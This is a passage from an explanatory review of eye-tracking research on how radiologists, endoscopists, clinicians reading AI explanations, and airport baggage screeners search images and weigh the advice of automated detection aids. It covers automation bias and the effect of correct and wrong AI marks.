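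This doesn't refute Pesapane's advice, because the radiologists never read a case unaided before seeing AI output. In both AI conditions, they saw the risk category immediately. A wrong category alone can greatly reduce accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with a suggested diagnostic category. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A category can't draw the eyes to the wrong place, so these readers must have stopped searching too soon or changed their judgment of what they saw. The experiment didn't record gaze, which might have shown which of these happened.

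### Three radiologists and 180 chest X-rays

In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tested marks that were visible from the start. Three radiologists, with 11, five and one years of experience, read 180 chest X-rays, of which 120 showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers told them that the boxes came from an AI system with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, but had actually chosen which X-rays got boxes to produce these figures. Boxes correctly marked 96 of the 120 lesions, and 12 of the 60 X-rays without a lesion had a false box. Of the 24 unmarked lesions, 12 were on X-rays with a box in the wrong place.

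The radiologists read all the X-rays with boxes first, and again without boxes at least two weeks later. For the 96 correctly marked lesions, the boxes had these average effects:

| Measure | Change with boxes |
|---|---|
| Reading time | 4.9 seconds longer |
| Time looking at the lesion | 1.3 seconds longer |
| Time to first fixation on the lesion | 1.3 seconds shorter |
| Length of the gaze path | 2,076 pixels (48 cm) longer |
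| Share of the lungs covered | 10.5 percentage points higher |

Matsumoto and colleagues call this pattern "find fast, verify thoroughly". One would expect the opposite if the boxes had replaced the radiologists' own search. The radiologists spent only 1.3 of the 4.9 extra seconds on the lesion.

However, the session with boxes always came first, so the radiologists may have read faster in the second session because they had become used to the software or had less patience for the same 180 images. Coverage also depends on reading time. The researchers measured it by dividing the lungs into small squares and counting those that the gaze path crossed, so a radiologist who spends longer on an image will usually cover more of it.

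The gaze analysis covers only correctly marked lesions, but the accuracy figures cover the unmarked ones too. The published percentages work out to these counts, in which "marked" and "unmarked" refer to the same lesions in both sessions:

| Radiologist's experience | Marked lesions found, with boxes (of 96) | Same lesions, without boxes | Unmarked lesions found, with boxes (of 24) | Same lesions, without boxes |
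|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 years | 80 | 67 | 17 | 14 |
| 5 years | 95 | 79 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 year | 82 | 61 | 13 | 11 |

All three found more of the marked lesions when they could see the boxes. Two of them also found slightly more of the unmarked lesions, but the radiologist with five years of experience found only two of those with the boxes, compared with 16 without them. Copying the boxes would have given a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, close to this radiologist's 80.8% and 81.7%. This radiologist found 95 lesions in total without the boxes and 97 with them, so the effect of the boxes can't be seen from the totals alone.

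Gaze on the marked lesions doesn't reveal this. With boxes, this radiologist, like the other two, looked at the lesions for longer and covered more of the lungs. The typical reading took 5.2 seconds, compared with 13 to 15 for the others, but this radiologist was also the fastest without boxes. To detect reliance on marks, researchers therefore need gaze data from images where the marks are wrong or missing. With three readers, the study can't show how common such reliance is.

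### Twelve radiologists and 150 mammograms

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) studied 12 Dutch screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience. The radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then, at least 52 days later, with a commercial AI system. The system showed a risk category as soon as a radiologist opened a case, and it showed marks if the radiologist clicked a button.

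With AI, the radiologists' AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant. The radiologists looked at the region around a cancer for 5.4 seconds with AI and 4.4 without it, and their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%. Coverage was low in both cases partly because the study used a large monitor that displayed four images at once. The radiologists didn't reach the cancers any sooner with AI, which makes sense because the marks weren't visible at first.

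The risk category seems to have affected how long the radiologists searched. Average reading time was roughly 30 seconds both with and without AI. But with AI, it fell from 25.1 to 20.1 seconds for cases in the low-risk category and rose from 36.7 to 47.2 seconds for cases in the medium-high category.

Gommers also reports that the radiologists covered 7.5% of the breast area before they displayed the marks and 4.7% afterwards. Gommers suggests that showing marks only on request helped the radiologists keep their own search strategy and may have limited automation bias. That is plausible, but a brief second look will cover less than a full first search even if marks have no effect on gaze, so comparing equal periods of time would be fairer.

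The missed cancers show what the radiologists gained. Gommers sorted them with a version of Kundel and Nodine's error classes that used a one-second threshold:

| Type of error | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Search (never looked at the region) | about 21 | about 10 |
| Recognition (looked for one second or less) | about 50 | about 24 |
| Decision (looked for longer) | about 94 | about 81 |
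| All missed cancers | 165 | 115 |

These counts are calculated from the published percentages. Decision errors also fell in number with AI, although their share of the misses rose from 57% to 71%. The AI system seems to have helped most with cancers that the radiologists would otherwise have overlooked or only glanced at, but the changes in the shares were not statistically significant.

Radiologists covered more of the image with marks in the chest X-ray study, but less with marks in the mammography study. In both studies, they covered more in whichever session came first. If people search less widely when they see the same images again, order alone could produce both results. Order can't explain everything, since radiologists in the mammography study spent slightly longer on each case in the second session. The studies also differed in the type of image and the timing of the marks. Until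 someone repeats them with a balanced order, neither is good evidence that marks widen or narrow search.

The mammography study also doesn't test what happens when an AI system gives false reassurance, because the system put none of the 75 cancers in the low-risk category. It rated four as intermediate risk. Radiologists recalled those four women for further tests in 22 of 48 readings without AI and 19 with it. Eight radiologists recalled one of the women without AI, but only four did with it.

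### Colonoscopy videos with AI boxes

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. The picture moves constantly, so a polyp may be visible for only a few seconds, and the boxes an AI system draws around possible polyps appear and disappear.

Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, showed 29 video clips to 21 people, 11 of them experienced. Seventeen clips contained one polyp each. The other 12 contained no polyps, but a 2020 version of a commercial AI system had marked false boxes on them. Everyone watched the clips with and without the AI's boxes, at least three weeks apart. Some people started with the boxes and others without, so the order of the sessions is unlikely to explain the results.

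With boxes, people's eyes traveled a median of 233 centimeters per clip, 6.5% less than the 249 centimeters without them. In clips without polyps, the drop was about 11%. Troya and colleagues suggest that people kept their gaze more focused because they were waiting for a box to appear, which may be efficient but risks missing a polyp that the system doesn't detect.

The experiment couldn't really test that risk. People found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps in both conditions, which leaves little room for improvement or harm, and Troya and colleagues give no separate results for polyps without a box. The boxes didn't make people faster. The system detected polyps in a median of 1.16 seconds, but people took 2.90 seconds to respond with the boxes and 2.97 without them. They may have spent the time after a box appeared checking it.

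If so, the checks often failed. People mistook normal tissue for a polyp in a median of six clips with boxes and four without. They looked at the false boxes for about 44% of the time the boxes were on the screen, so they had often looked at the tissue that should have shown them the box was wrong.

A narrower gaze could matter more in a real examination. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, a news item from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a trial with 400 patients in which some doctors received eye-tracking feedback that guided their gaze towards the periphery. Doctors with the feedback found adenomas, the polyps most likely to become cancerous, in 53.3% of patients, compared with 39.2% in the group with ordinary colonoscopy. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between gaze and detection, because the feedback was randomly assigned by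 patient. But the trial doesn't show that a 6.5% drop in eye travel causes missed adenomas, since people can move their eyes less and still look at the edges.

Doctors watching a video also don't steer the camera, as they would during a colonoscopy. If a doctor moves the camera on too soon, a polyp behind a fold may never appear on the screen. This might help explain why, according to *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, a recent meta-analysis that included everyday practice found no improvement in adenoma detection with AI systems. A registered study at Radboud University Medical Center, *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection*, enrolled 52 participants to examine gaze during live colonoscopies.

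### Cancers that the AI system missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, deliberately included many cases that the AI had got wrong. Ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years of experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

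For the cancers that the AI system missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and their fixations fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that readers searched less when the AI system failed to highlight the right area, and that this led to undetected cancers. Fixations didn't change when the AI output was correct, which makes it less likely that readers were just less thorough the second time.

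The drop in fixations looks too small to explain the loss. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases without visible marks. At the two fixation rates, they would have made about 11 fixations instead of 12. One missing fixation could account for a fall of 32 percentage points only if it was very often the one that would have landed on the cancer. People normally make about three fixations a second, so the analysis probably counted only some of them, such as those in certain areas or above a long minimum duration. The eye-tracking data show only that gaze changed slightly in the same cases in which accuracy fell a lot, although Pesapane writes that they explained the mechanism. The readers may have looked at the cancers and dismissed them because there was no mark.

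Another result suggests that readers may instead have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. When the AI system raised a false alarm about a healthy woman, readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, although a mark should have made them more suspicious. Greater reluctance would lead readers both to miss more cancers and to raise fewer false alarms. Asking a second group to read the cases twice without AI would show how much of the change came from rereading.

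### Efficient search or lost protection

A radiologist who covers less of each image when using an AI system may be searching efficiently, because she spends less time on areas that the system has correctly left unmarked. Low coverage is not in itself evidence of poor search. Van der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues (2016), in *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*, found two studies in which experts covered less of a chest X-ray than less skilled readers did. But in two studies of chest CT scans, which radiologists scroll through slice by slice, better performance went with more coverage.

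The AI system in the 2025 mammography study was also very accurate, with an AUC of 0.99 on its own compared with 0.97 for radiologists using it. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Jeremy Wolfe, one of the researchers in the 2012 CAD study, wrote in an editorial that the readers could have trusted the system more. On those cases, they might have done better by searching less and relying more on its scores.

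The other interpretation is that radiologists who search less lose a second chance to find cancers the AI system misses. In Taib and colleagues' study, a typical reader would have missed 29 of every 100 such cancers without AI and 61 with it.

Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how many lesions the system marks. Let *m* be the share of lesions that it marks, *g* the gain in detecting those lesions when the marks are visible, and *l* the loss in detecting the others. The overall change in sensitivity is

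$$\Delta = m\,g-(1-m)\,l$$

Across the three radiologists in Matsumoto and colleagues' study, *m* was 0.8. Detection rose by 17.4 percentage points for marked lesions and fell by 12.5 for unmarked ones, for an overall gain of 11.4 points. If the loss on unmarked lesions were 32 points, as in Taib and colleagues' study, a system that marks 80% of lesions would have to improve detection of marked lesions by eight points to offset it, while one that marks 95% would need an improvement of only 1.7 points.

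By this calculation, efficient allocation is the better description if the system is very accurate and stays that way. In an editorial on Taib and colleagues' study, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers might miss a change in performance after an update to the AI system or the mammography device. Hall reports that Clauser advises each hospital to test its AI system regularly on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients.

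Laboratory studies may also give a poor estimate of *g* and *l*, because they contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does. Half of the women in the mammography study had cancer. In North American screening, about 0.4% do, according to Wolfe's editorial, which Hall (2025) cites in *Mammography Study*. People search less persistently for rare things. Brunyé and colleagues cite an experiment in which detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites research in which accurate CAD reduced the misses that come with rarity, while inaccurate CAD increased missed cancers.

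A large Swedish trial tested AI support in real screening. It randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists, according to EMJ's *AI-Supported Mammograms Favourable to Double Reading*. In the AI group, the system sorted mammograms to be read by one radiologist or two. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Some interval cancers grow quickly or are invisible on the earlier mammogram, but radiologists overlooked others, so the rate should rise if AI support makes screening much worse at catching cancer.

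Gommers and colleagues published the full results, covering about 106,000 women, in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Ecancer reported in January 2026 that interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload.

The trial makes it unlikely that relying on this AI system did enough harm to cancel its benefits. But it didn't measure gaze, so it can't show whether radiologists searched less. They may also have missed some cancers because the system left them unmarked, without this being visible in the overall rate. To find those cancers, researchers would have to review the screening mammograms of women with interval cancers and check which cancers were visible but unmarked. Gaze recordings from the original readings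 would then show whether the radiologists had looked at those cancers.

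## Do clinicians who look at an AI explanation examine the advice?

A box on an X-ray shows a radiologist where an AI system found a possible nodule, but not why the system flagged it. Many developers therefore add an explanation, hoping it will help clinicians recognize when a recommendation is made for a bad reason. For example, if an AI system recommends a low drug dose because of a high creatinine level, the physician can look up the creatinine and reject the advice if the level is normal.

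An explanation is output from the aid, so time spent looking at it is weak evidence that a clinician checked the advice, unless the clinician also looked at the raw data behind it.

### The main kinds of explanation

A saliency heatmap colors the parts of an image that most influenced the AI system's output. A feature list ranks inputs such as age and blood pressure by their influence, and other systems show similar past cases. A text explanation gives the reason in words. In an example from Chanda and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the reason given for a melanoma diagnosis is that lines radiate from part of the lesion's edge.

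Moradizeyveh, Hanif and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-Guided Multimodal Fusion*, describe a common way to make a heatmap, called Grad-CAM. An image-recognition network produces many feature maps, which are grids of numbers that are high where the image contains a pattern the network has learned. Grad-CAM first calculates how much the score for a diagnosis *c* would change if the numbers in feature map *k* changed slightly, and averages this over all *Z* positions in the grid:

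$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $y^c$ is the score and $A^k_{ij}$ is the number at position *i*, *j*. The program then adds up the maps, using these averages as weights, and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$L_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Finally, it enlarges the grid to the size of the image and colors it. The smooth colors make the result look more precise than it is, because the grid can be very coarse. ResNet-50, the network in this study, reduces an image to 7 by 7 positions in its last layer, so on a chest X-ray 35 centimeters wide, each position is 5 centimeters wide, which is wider than any nodule.

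A heatmap can expose some of the AI's mistakes. If the brightest area is a label in the corner of the X-ray, the radiologist has good reason to reject the diagnosis. But if the AI mistakes a crossing rib for a nodule, the heatmap will probably be brightest over the rib, just as it would be over a real nodule. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest average score of the techniques they rated. One complained that the map showed where the AI was looking but not how confident it was.

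Studies of clinicians' decisions give heatmaps mixed support. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues gave 94 radiographers and students heatmaps and diagnoses from an AI system that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, which is when an explanation should be most useful. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment with 85 healthcare practitioners, text explanations led to over-reliance, and adding heatmaps reduced it. Neither experiment recorded gaze, so people may have looked at the X-ray again because of the heatmaps or just become more skeptical of the text.

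*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Explanations that show which inputs mattered, such as heatmaps, often improved clinicians' opinions of the system but had a less clear effect on their decisions.

### Intensive care physicians with safe and unsafe advice

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether physicians pay more attention to explanations when the AI's advice is dangerous. Nineteen intensive care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses in a hospital simulation suite. Each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using a mannequin, a vital signs monitor and a paper chart. An experimenter playing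 the nurse then asked the physician for doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

After the physicians answered, a large screen showed an AI system's recommended doses, and they could change their own. The researchers had invented the recommendations. Four were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. Four explanations appeared alongside each recommendation:

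- a text description of how much better the AI system rated its recommendation than the alternatives
- the predicted effect of dose changes on short-term mortality
- the five inputs with the most influence on the recommendation
- the three past cases with the most influence on the system's training

Physicians looked at the AI screen significantly more when the advice was unsafe. The last row of this table is calculated from the others, on the assumption that the published figures for explanations are averages per explanation:

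| Average fixations per scenario | Safe advice | Unsafe advice | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 | 962 | 37% |
| Each explanation | 75 | 94 | 25% |
| AI screen without the four explanations | 404 | 586 | 45% |

On these figures, the four explanations received 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or 29%, so Nagendran and colleagues go too far in attributing the extra looking almost entirely to the recommendation itself. The increase for the explanations was not statistically significant, but the researchers acknowledge that they had too few physicians to detect a difference.

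The fixation counts are suspiciously high. At three fixations a second, 962 fixations would take 5.3 minutes, which is nearly all of the 5.4 minutes that a whole scenario took on average, including the examination of the patient. The software may have split fixations or counted some more than once. The comparison between safe and unsafe advice can still be sound if the software did this equally for both.

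Physicians rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but they may not have needed the explanations to do so. They had just named their own doses, so an extreme recommendation would have stood out. To find out whether they verified the advice, a researcher would need to count how often they looked at the chart and monitor, which held the raw data, after the advice appeared.

Nagendran and colleagues also measured how far the advice moved each physician's dose:

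$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

A physician who starts at 100 milliliters of fluid, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150 has an influence score of 0.25. The researchers found no strong evidence that this score was related to the number of fixations, for either safe or unsafe advice.

How long physicians looked at an explanation didn't match how useful they found it either. They rated the past cases 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. Yet the past cases drew the most gaze for their size of the four explanations, 6.1 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 3.3 times for the ranked inputs. The past cases contained more text, so physicians may have looked at them longer just to read them.

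The biggest weakness is that each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Physicians might have noticed that an explanation didn't fit an unsafe dose, but the explanation contained no new clue to the mistake, so the experiment can't show whether physicians would use such a clue.

### Does gaze return to the plain image?

Heatmaps are especially hard to study with an eye tracker because they lie on top of the raw data. A radiologist who fixates on a red patch over the upper lobe may be examining the tissue under the color or only the color. She can also compare the two without moving her eyes, so the eye tracker may record no cross-checks.

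*ECR- User Friendly AI Study eye tracking results*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes a study that recorded the gaze of 24 imaging professionals and students as they viewed chest X-rays with four types of AI output, including salience maps. It mentions "interesting patterns" in their fixations but gives no figures, so it is still unclear whether a salience map leads people to the finding or keeps them looking at the colored region.

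When clinicians can turn an AI overlay on and off, researchers can see when they return to the plain image. Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues (2024), in *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, gave dentists this option while they looked for tooth decay on X-rays. On average, the dentists viewed the plain X-ray for 47 seconds before first turning the overlay on, and they kept it on for only 24% of their viewing time.

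The dentists also looked back and forth between the X-ray and the AI system's list of findings, with 912 transitions from the list to the X-ray and 896 in the other direction. When the dentists had no AI support, the researchers still recorded 131 and 127 transitions involving the area where the list would have been. Some of the transitions with AI may therefore have been tracking errors or stray glances, but probably not most. The study measured usability, not whether the dentists caught the system's mistakes.

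Clinicians may also turn an explanation off because it is getting in the way. In *Co-Annotator* (2026), a study of AI support for diagnosing an eye disease, residents switched off diffuse overlays and asked for two or three main points instead. A log would record the return to the plain image, but not whether the resident had dismissed the AI's reasons or was about to test them.

### Looking more when the advice seems wrong

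*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 skin lesions each. The dermatologists first saw the lesions with only the AI system's diagnosis, then saw them again with text and highlighted regions explaining the diagnosis. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, although seeing the images a second time may have helped.

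| Average fixations per lesion | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the AI | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed | 19.6 | 22.7 |

When clinicians disagreed with the AI, they made 5.4 extra fixations without an explanation and 6.0 with one. The explanation therefore can't account for most of the extra fixations. Difficult lesions may have caused both the disagreement and the longer search.

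The explanations added only about three fixations per lesion. The sample explanation has 22 words, which would normally take a dozen or more fixations to read in full. If the counts include fixations on the explanation, dermatologists may have skimmed it, recognized a familiar phrase from its first few words, or spent less time on a lesion they had already seen. Separate counts for the text, the highlighted region and the rest of the lesion would help distinguish these possibilities.

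*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring verification. Fifty-six medical students and physicians judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, with AI advice that was wrong on six of them. Half of the participants could open an evidence card listing the part of the X-ray to inspect and the signs to look for. The card had no heatmap or second diagnosis.

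When the advice was wrong, participants who had access to the card made more cross-checks:

| Measure, wrong advice only | Without card | With card |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-checks per X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Time looking at the X-ray | 4.26 s | 5.12 s |
| Wrong advice rejected | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The count may understate the difference because it includes only direct transitions between the advice and the X-ray, so it misses the times participants looked at the card in between. But participants spent about the same share of their decision time on the X-ray, so they looked at it longer mainly because they took longer to decide.

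The extra cross-checks had little visible effect on decisions. The percentages correspond to about 95 rejections out of 168 with the card and 86 out of 168 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither group did much better than a coin toss, which would reject half of the wrong recommendations. Some participants probably returned to the right evidence and still couldn't interpret it.

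Both groups also cross-checked more when the advice was wrong, but the wrong advice always came with the same six X-rays. Those images may have been harder to read, and the researchers' rough difficulty scores can't fully correct for this. The comparison between people with and without the card is more reliable because both groups saw the same images with the same advice.

### Why a match with experts' gaze doesn't show checking

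Other studies compare AI heatmaps with where experts look. *MMNavAgent* (2026) compares an AI system's heatmaps of tissue slides with pathologists' eye-tracking data. *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions* does the same for photographs of faces. The review *Eye Tracking-Enhanced Deep Learning for Medical Image Analysis* treats a strong match as validation that a model's predictions are interpretable.

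A match is evidence about the model. It may show that the system relies on the lesion rather than on an irrelevant label, but a system can use the right area and still reach the wrong diagnosis. Some overlap also occurs by chance. Two unrelated maps that each cover half of an image will share about a third of their combined area on average.

None of this shows whether a clinician checks the system's advice. Suppose a heatmap covers exactly the area that expert radiologists examine. A radiologist who inspects that area and one who just follows the color will both match the experts' gaze. Researchers could distinguish the two by planting errors in the advice.

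### Scrutiny or confusion?

A clinician may look at an explanation for a long time because she is testing the AI's reasoning or because she can't understand it. Chanda and colleagues note that fixation counts can indicate interest or confusion, and that eye tracking can't show why someone looked at something. Castner and colleagues suggest that high counts can also mean the screen contains more to look at.

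The two interpretations lead to different predictions:

| Evidence | Scrutiny | Confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Next look after the explanation | The spot or value it mentions | The same words again, or an unrelated area |
| Explanation contradicts the raw data | Longer look | Little change |
| Same reason in harder wording | Little change | Longer look |
| Wrong advice | Longer looks go with more rejections | Longer looks don't help |

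None of these signs is conclusive alone. A confused physician may check the advice against the raw data because the explanation didn't help. Han and colleagues also caution that frequent switching may reflect uncertainty or the demands of the interface.

Clinicians can also study an explanation and still misunderstand it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), healthcare professionals wore eye-tracking glasses and thought aloud while they used AI forecasts of staffing needs. The participants often misinterpreted the ranges that showed how uncertain the forecasts were. Someone who misreads a range could still look careful in gaze data, so researchers also need to ask participants what they think the explanation means.

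An experiment could test whether physicians look longer at an explanation because they are scrutinizing it or because it confuses them. It would independently vary whether the explanation fits the patient's data and whether its wording is easy or hard. All versions should be the same length, and each patient's data should appear with both right and wrong advice. If physicians look longer at a plainly worded explanation that contradicts the chart, then go to the chart and reject the advice, scrutiny is the better interpretation. If they look longer only when the wording is hard and accept wrong advice just as often, the explanation is taking up their time without helping them check the advice.

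## Airport baggage screeners and automated threat detection

Airport screeners often take only about six seconds to search an X-ray image of a bag for guns, knives and bombs, as Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) report in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. The scanner colors organic material orange, metal blue, and anything in between green. Organic material includes most explosives, but also food and clothing. Objects look transparent, and where two overlap, the color reflects the average of both, so a knife lying across a packet of food can turn partly green. The screener either clears the bag or rejects it, and rejected bags are usually searched by hand.

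Explosives detection software can help screeners by drawing a frame around any area of the bag that might contain explosive material. On newer CT scanners, which produce a 3D image, it colors the area instead, according to *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026), a newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss center that studies and trains screeners. A screener can check the frame by looking inside it, but it marks only possible explosives, and the same bag may contain a knife elsewhere. Researchers therefore need two gaze scores, one for looks inside the frame and one for how much of the rest of the bag the screener searched.

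Some software raises an alarm for the whole bag without marking a location. Because no marker draws the screener's eyes to one spot, the time to first fixation on a threat reflects the screener's own search.

Software can also clear bags without human inspection. In hold baggage screening, people inspect only the bags that set off an alarm. The Canadian Air Transport Security Authority (CATSA) is testing the same arrangement for carry-on bags, according to its *Beyond the Checkpoint*. In April 2026, the manufacturer Smiths Detection (2026) announced European certification for software that detects prohibited items, and said this cleared the way for "alarm-only screening". Screeners never see the bags that the software clears, so there are no eye movements to record for those bags.

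### What practice changes

Most eye-tracking research on baggage screening involves people searching without an automated aid. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (2004), McCarley, Kramer and colleagues asked whether practice makes people better at scanning a bag or at recognizing what they look at. Sixteen young adults who were not screeners searched 300 bags in each of five sessions. One bag in five contained a knife, and participants learned after each bag whether they had been right.

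| Measure | First session | Fourth session |
|---|---|---|
| Knives fixated | 69% | 66% |
| Fixated knives found | 77% | 89% |
| Knives found without a fixation | 54% | 61% |
| Saccades before first fixating the knife | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Time to clear a bag with no knife | 3.9 s | 2.1 s |

Practice made people faster at scanning but no more likely to fixate the knife. They found more knives mainly because they recognized more of the ones they fixated. When the researchers switched to knives participants hadn't seen before, in the fifth session, recognition of fixated knives fell from 89% to 85%. McCarley and colleagues conclude that training should use as many different threats as possible to teach recognition, and shouldn't try to change how screeners move their eyes.

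Participants also found many knives without looking straight at them. In the first session, they didn't fixate 31% of the knives but still found 54% of those. These made up about a quarter of all the knives they found. Guessing can't explain this, because participants reported a knife in only about 5% of the bags without one. Many of the knives were several degrees of visual angle long, so people could recognize some of them with peripheral vision and press the key at once. A researcher who treated every unfixated knife as unchecked would be wrong about more than half of them.

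The researchers also defined a fixation on the knife generously, counting any within two degrees of a rectangle drawn around it. Even for the smallest knife, that region was about 15% of the area of the largest bag. Participants may therefore have only looked near some of the "fixated" knives they missed.

Few gaze studies have tested working screeners. Liu, Gale and Song (2010), in *Detection of terrorist threats in air passenger luggage*, recorded the eye movements of screeners and untrained people as they searched 30 images for guns, knives and explosive devices. This comparison can't show on its own how experience changes gaze, because people who are good at searching may be more likely to become screeners. The Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2024) describes a study that tracked the eyes of 39 screeners at work in an Australian airport. The screeners changed the colors of images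 and asked colleagues for help deciding whether an object was a threat. Asking a colleague is a form of checking that gaze scores would not measure. Neither study set out to test an automated aid.

### Rare threats in bags and in mammograms

Real bombs almost never appear at a checkpoint. Donnelly and colleagues report that when targets are rare, people fixate fewer objects, take longer to reach the target and are less likely to recognize it once they fixate it. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer have the same problem. But airports can make threats less rare by projecting fictional threats into images of real bags, which raises the share of bags with a threat to about 2% to 4%. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this also gives screeners frequent feedback, whereas a radiologist may not learn about a missed cancer until another doctor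 diagnoses it. However, screeners have little idea where to look first, because passengers can put anything anywhere in a bag, while breasts and lungs have a familiar structure.

### Gaze when software marks a threat

There is hardly any evidence on how automated marks change screeners' gaze. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes an eye-tracking experiment with software that highlights knives and guns. The researchers wanted to know how much a correct highlight improves detection, whether screeners do worse when the software misses a threat, and whether they concentrate less when using it. CASRA announced the experiment in June 2025, before analyzing the data, and gave no results, so there are no published figures from it for how much sooner screeners fixate a marked threat, how much of the bag they search outside the mark, or how often they look at an unmarked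 threat and still miss it.

Studies of marks on medical images can't fill this gap because the software in them usually marks the same kind of thing the radiologist is looking for. A baggage screener with explosives software has to check a frame for explosives and search the rest of the bag for other threats.

### Wrong frames and missed knives

The best evidence on this problem comes from a performance study, which didn't record where screeners looked. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analyzed data from 99 working screeners who searched 534 bags for bombs, guns and knives. They had up to 15 seconds for each bag, a limit that many airports use. Simulated software put a red frame around 48 of the 64 bombs. It also drew 32 wrong frames, and the researchers varied where these appeared:

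| Group | Wrong frames on harmless bags | Wrong frames on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 32 |
| Both | 16 | 16 |

A miscue is a frame in the wrong place when there is a real threat elsewhere in the bag. Screeners in the two groups with miscues found knives about eight percentage points less often than screeners in the group without miscues. The results for guns, which are easier to recognize, were less clear.

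The eight-point drop probably understates the harm from a single miscue. In the group with only miscues, 16 of the 32 bags with a knife had a wrong frame. If the frames did harm only in those bags, detection there must have fallen by about 16 points. The group with both kinds of error did no better on knives, although only eight of its 32 knife bags had a wrong frame, so detection in those eight may have fallen even more.

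Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners who saw only miscues had good reason to keep searching, because they could learn that a wrong frame meant there was a threat elsewhere in the bag. A wrong frame was a less reliable clue for the group that saw both kinds of error. At an airport, it does not indicate a threat elsewhere in the bag, because nearly all wrong frames are on harmless bags.

The screeners were good at judging whether a frame was correct. Compliance, the share of framed bags in which a screener marked the framed object as a threat, was far higher for correct frames than for wrong ones, and lowest for wrong frames in the group with only miscues. Trust ratings averaged about 3 out of 7 in all three groups, so a trust questionnaire would not have identified the screeners who were missing more knives.

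Huegli and colleagues take the compliance results as evidence against complacency, and argue that screeners can't become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are correct. But compliance measures only how well screeners checked the framed area, and they could check it carefully while still neglecting the rest of the bag.

The share of correct frames would also be much lower at an airport than the 60% in the experiment. Suppose 1% of bags contained a bomb, far more than in reality, and the software framed 75% of the bombs and 7% of the other bags. Out of 1,000 bags, it would correctly frame about eight and wrongly frame about 69, so only about 10% of frames would be right. Screeners who have dismissed dozens of wrong frames in a row may start dismissing them without looking properly at the bag.

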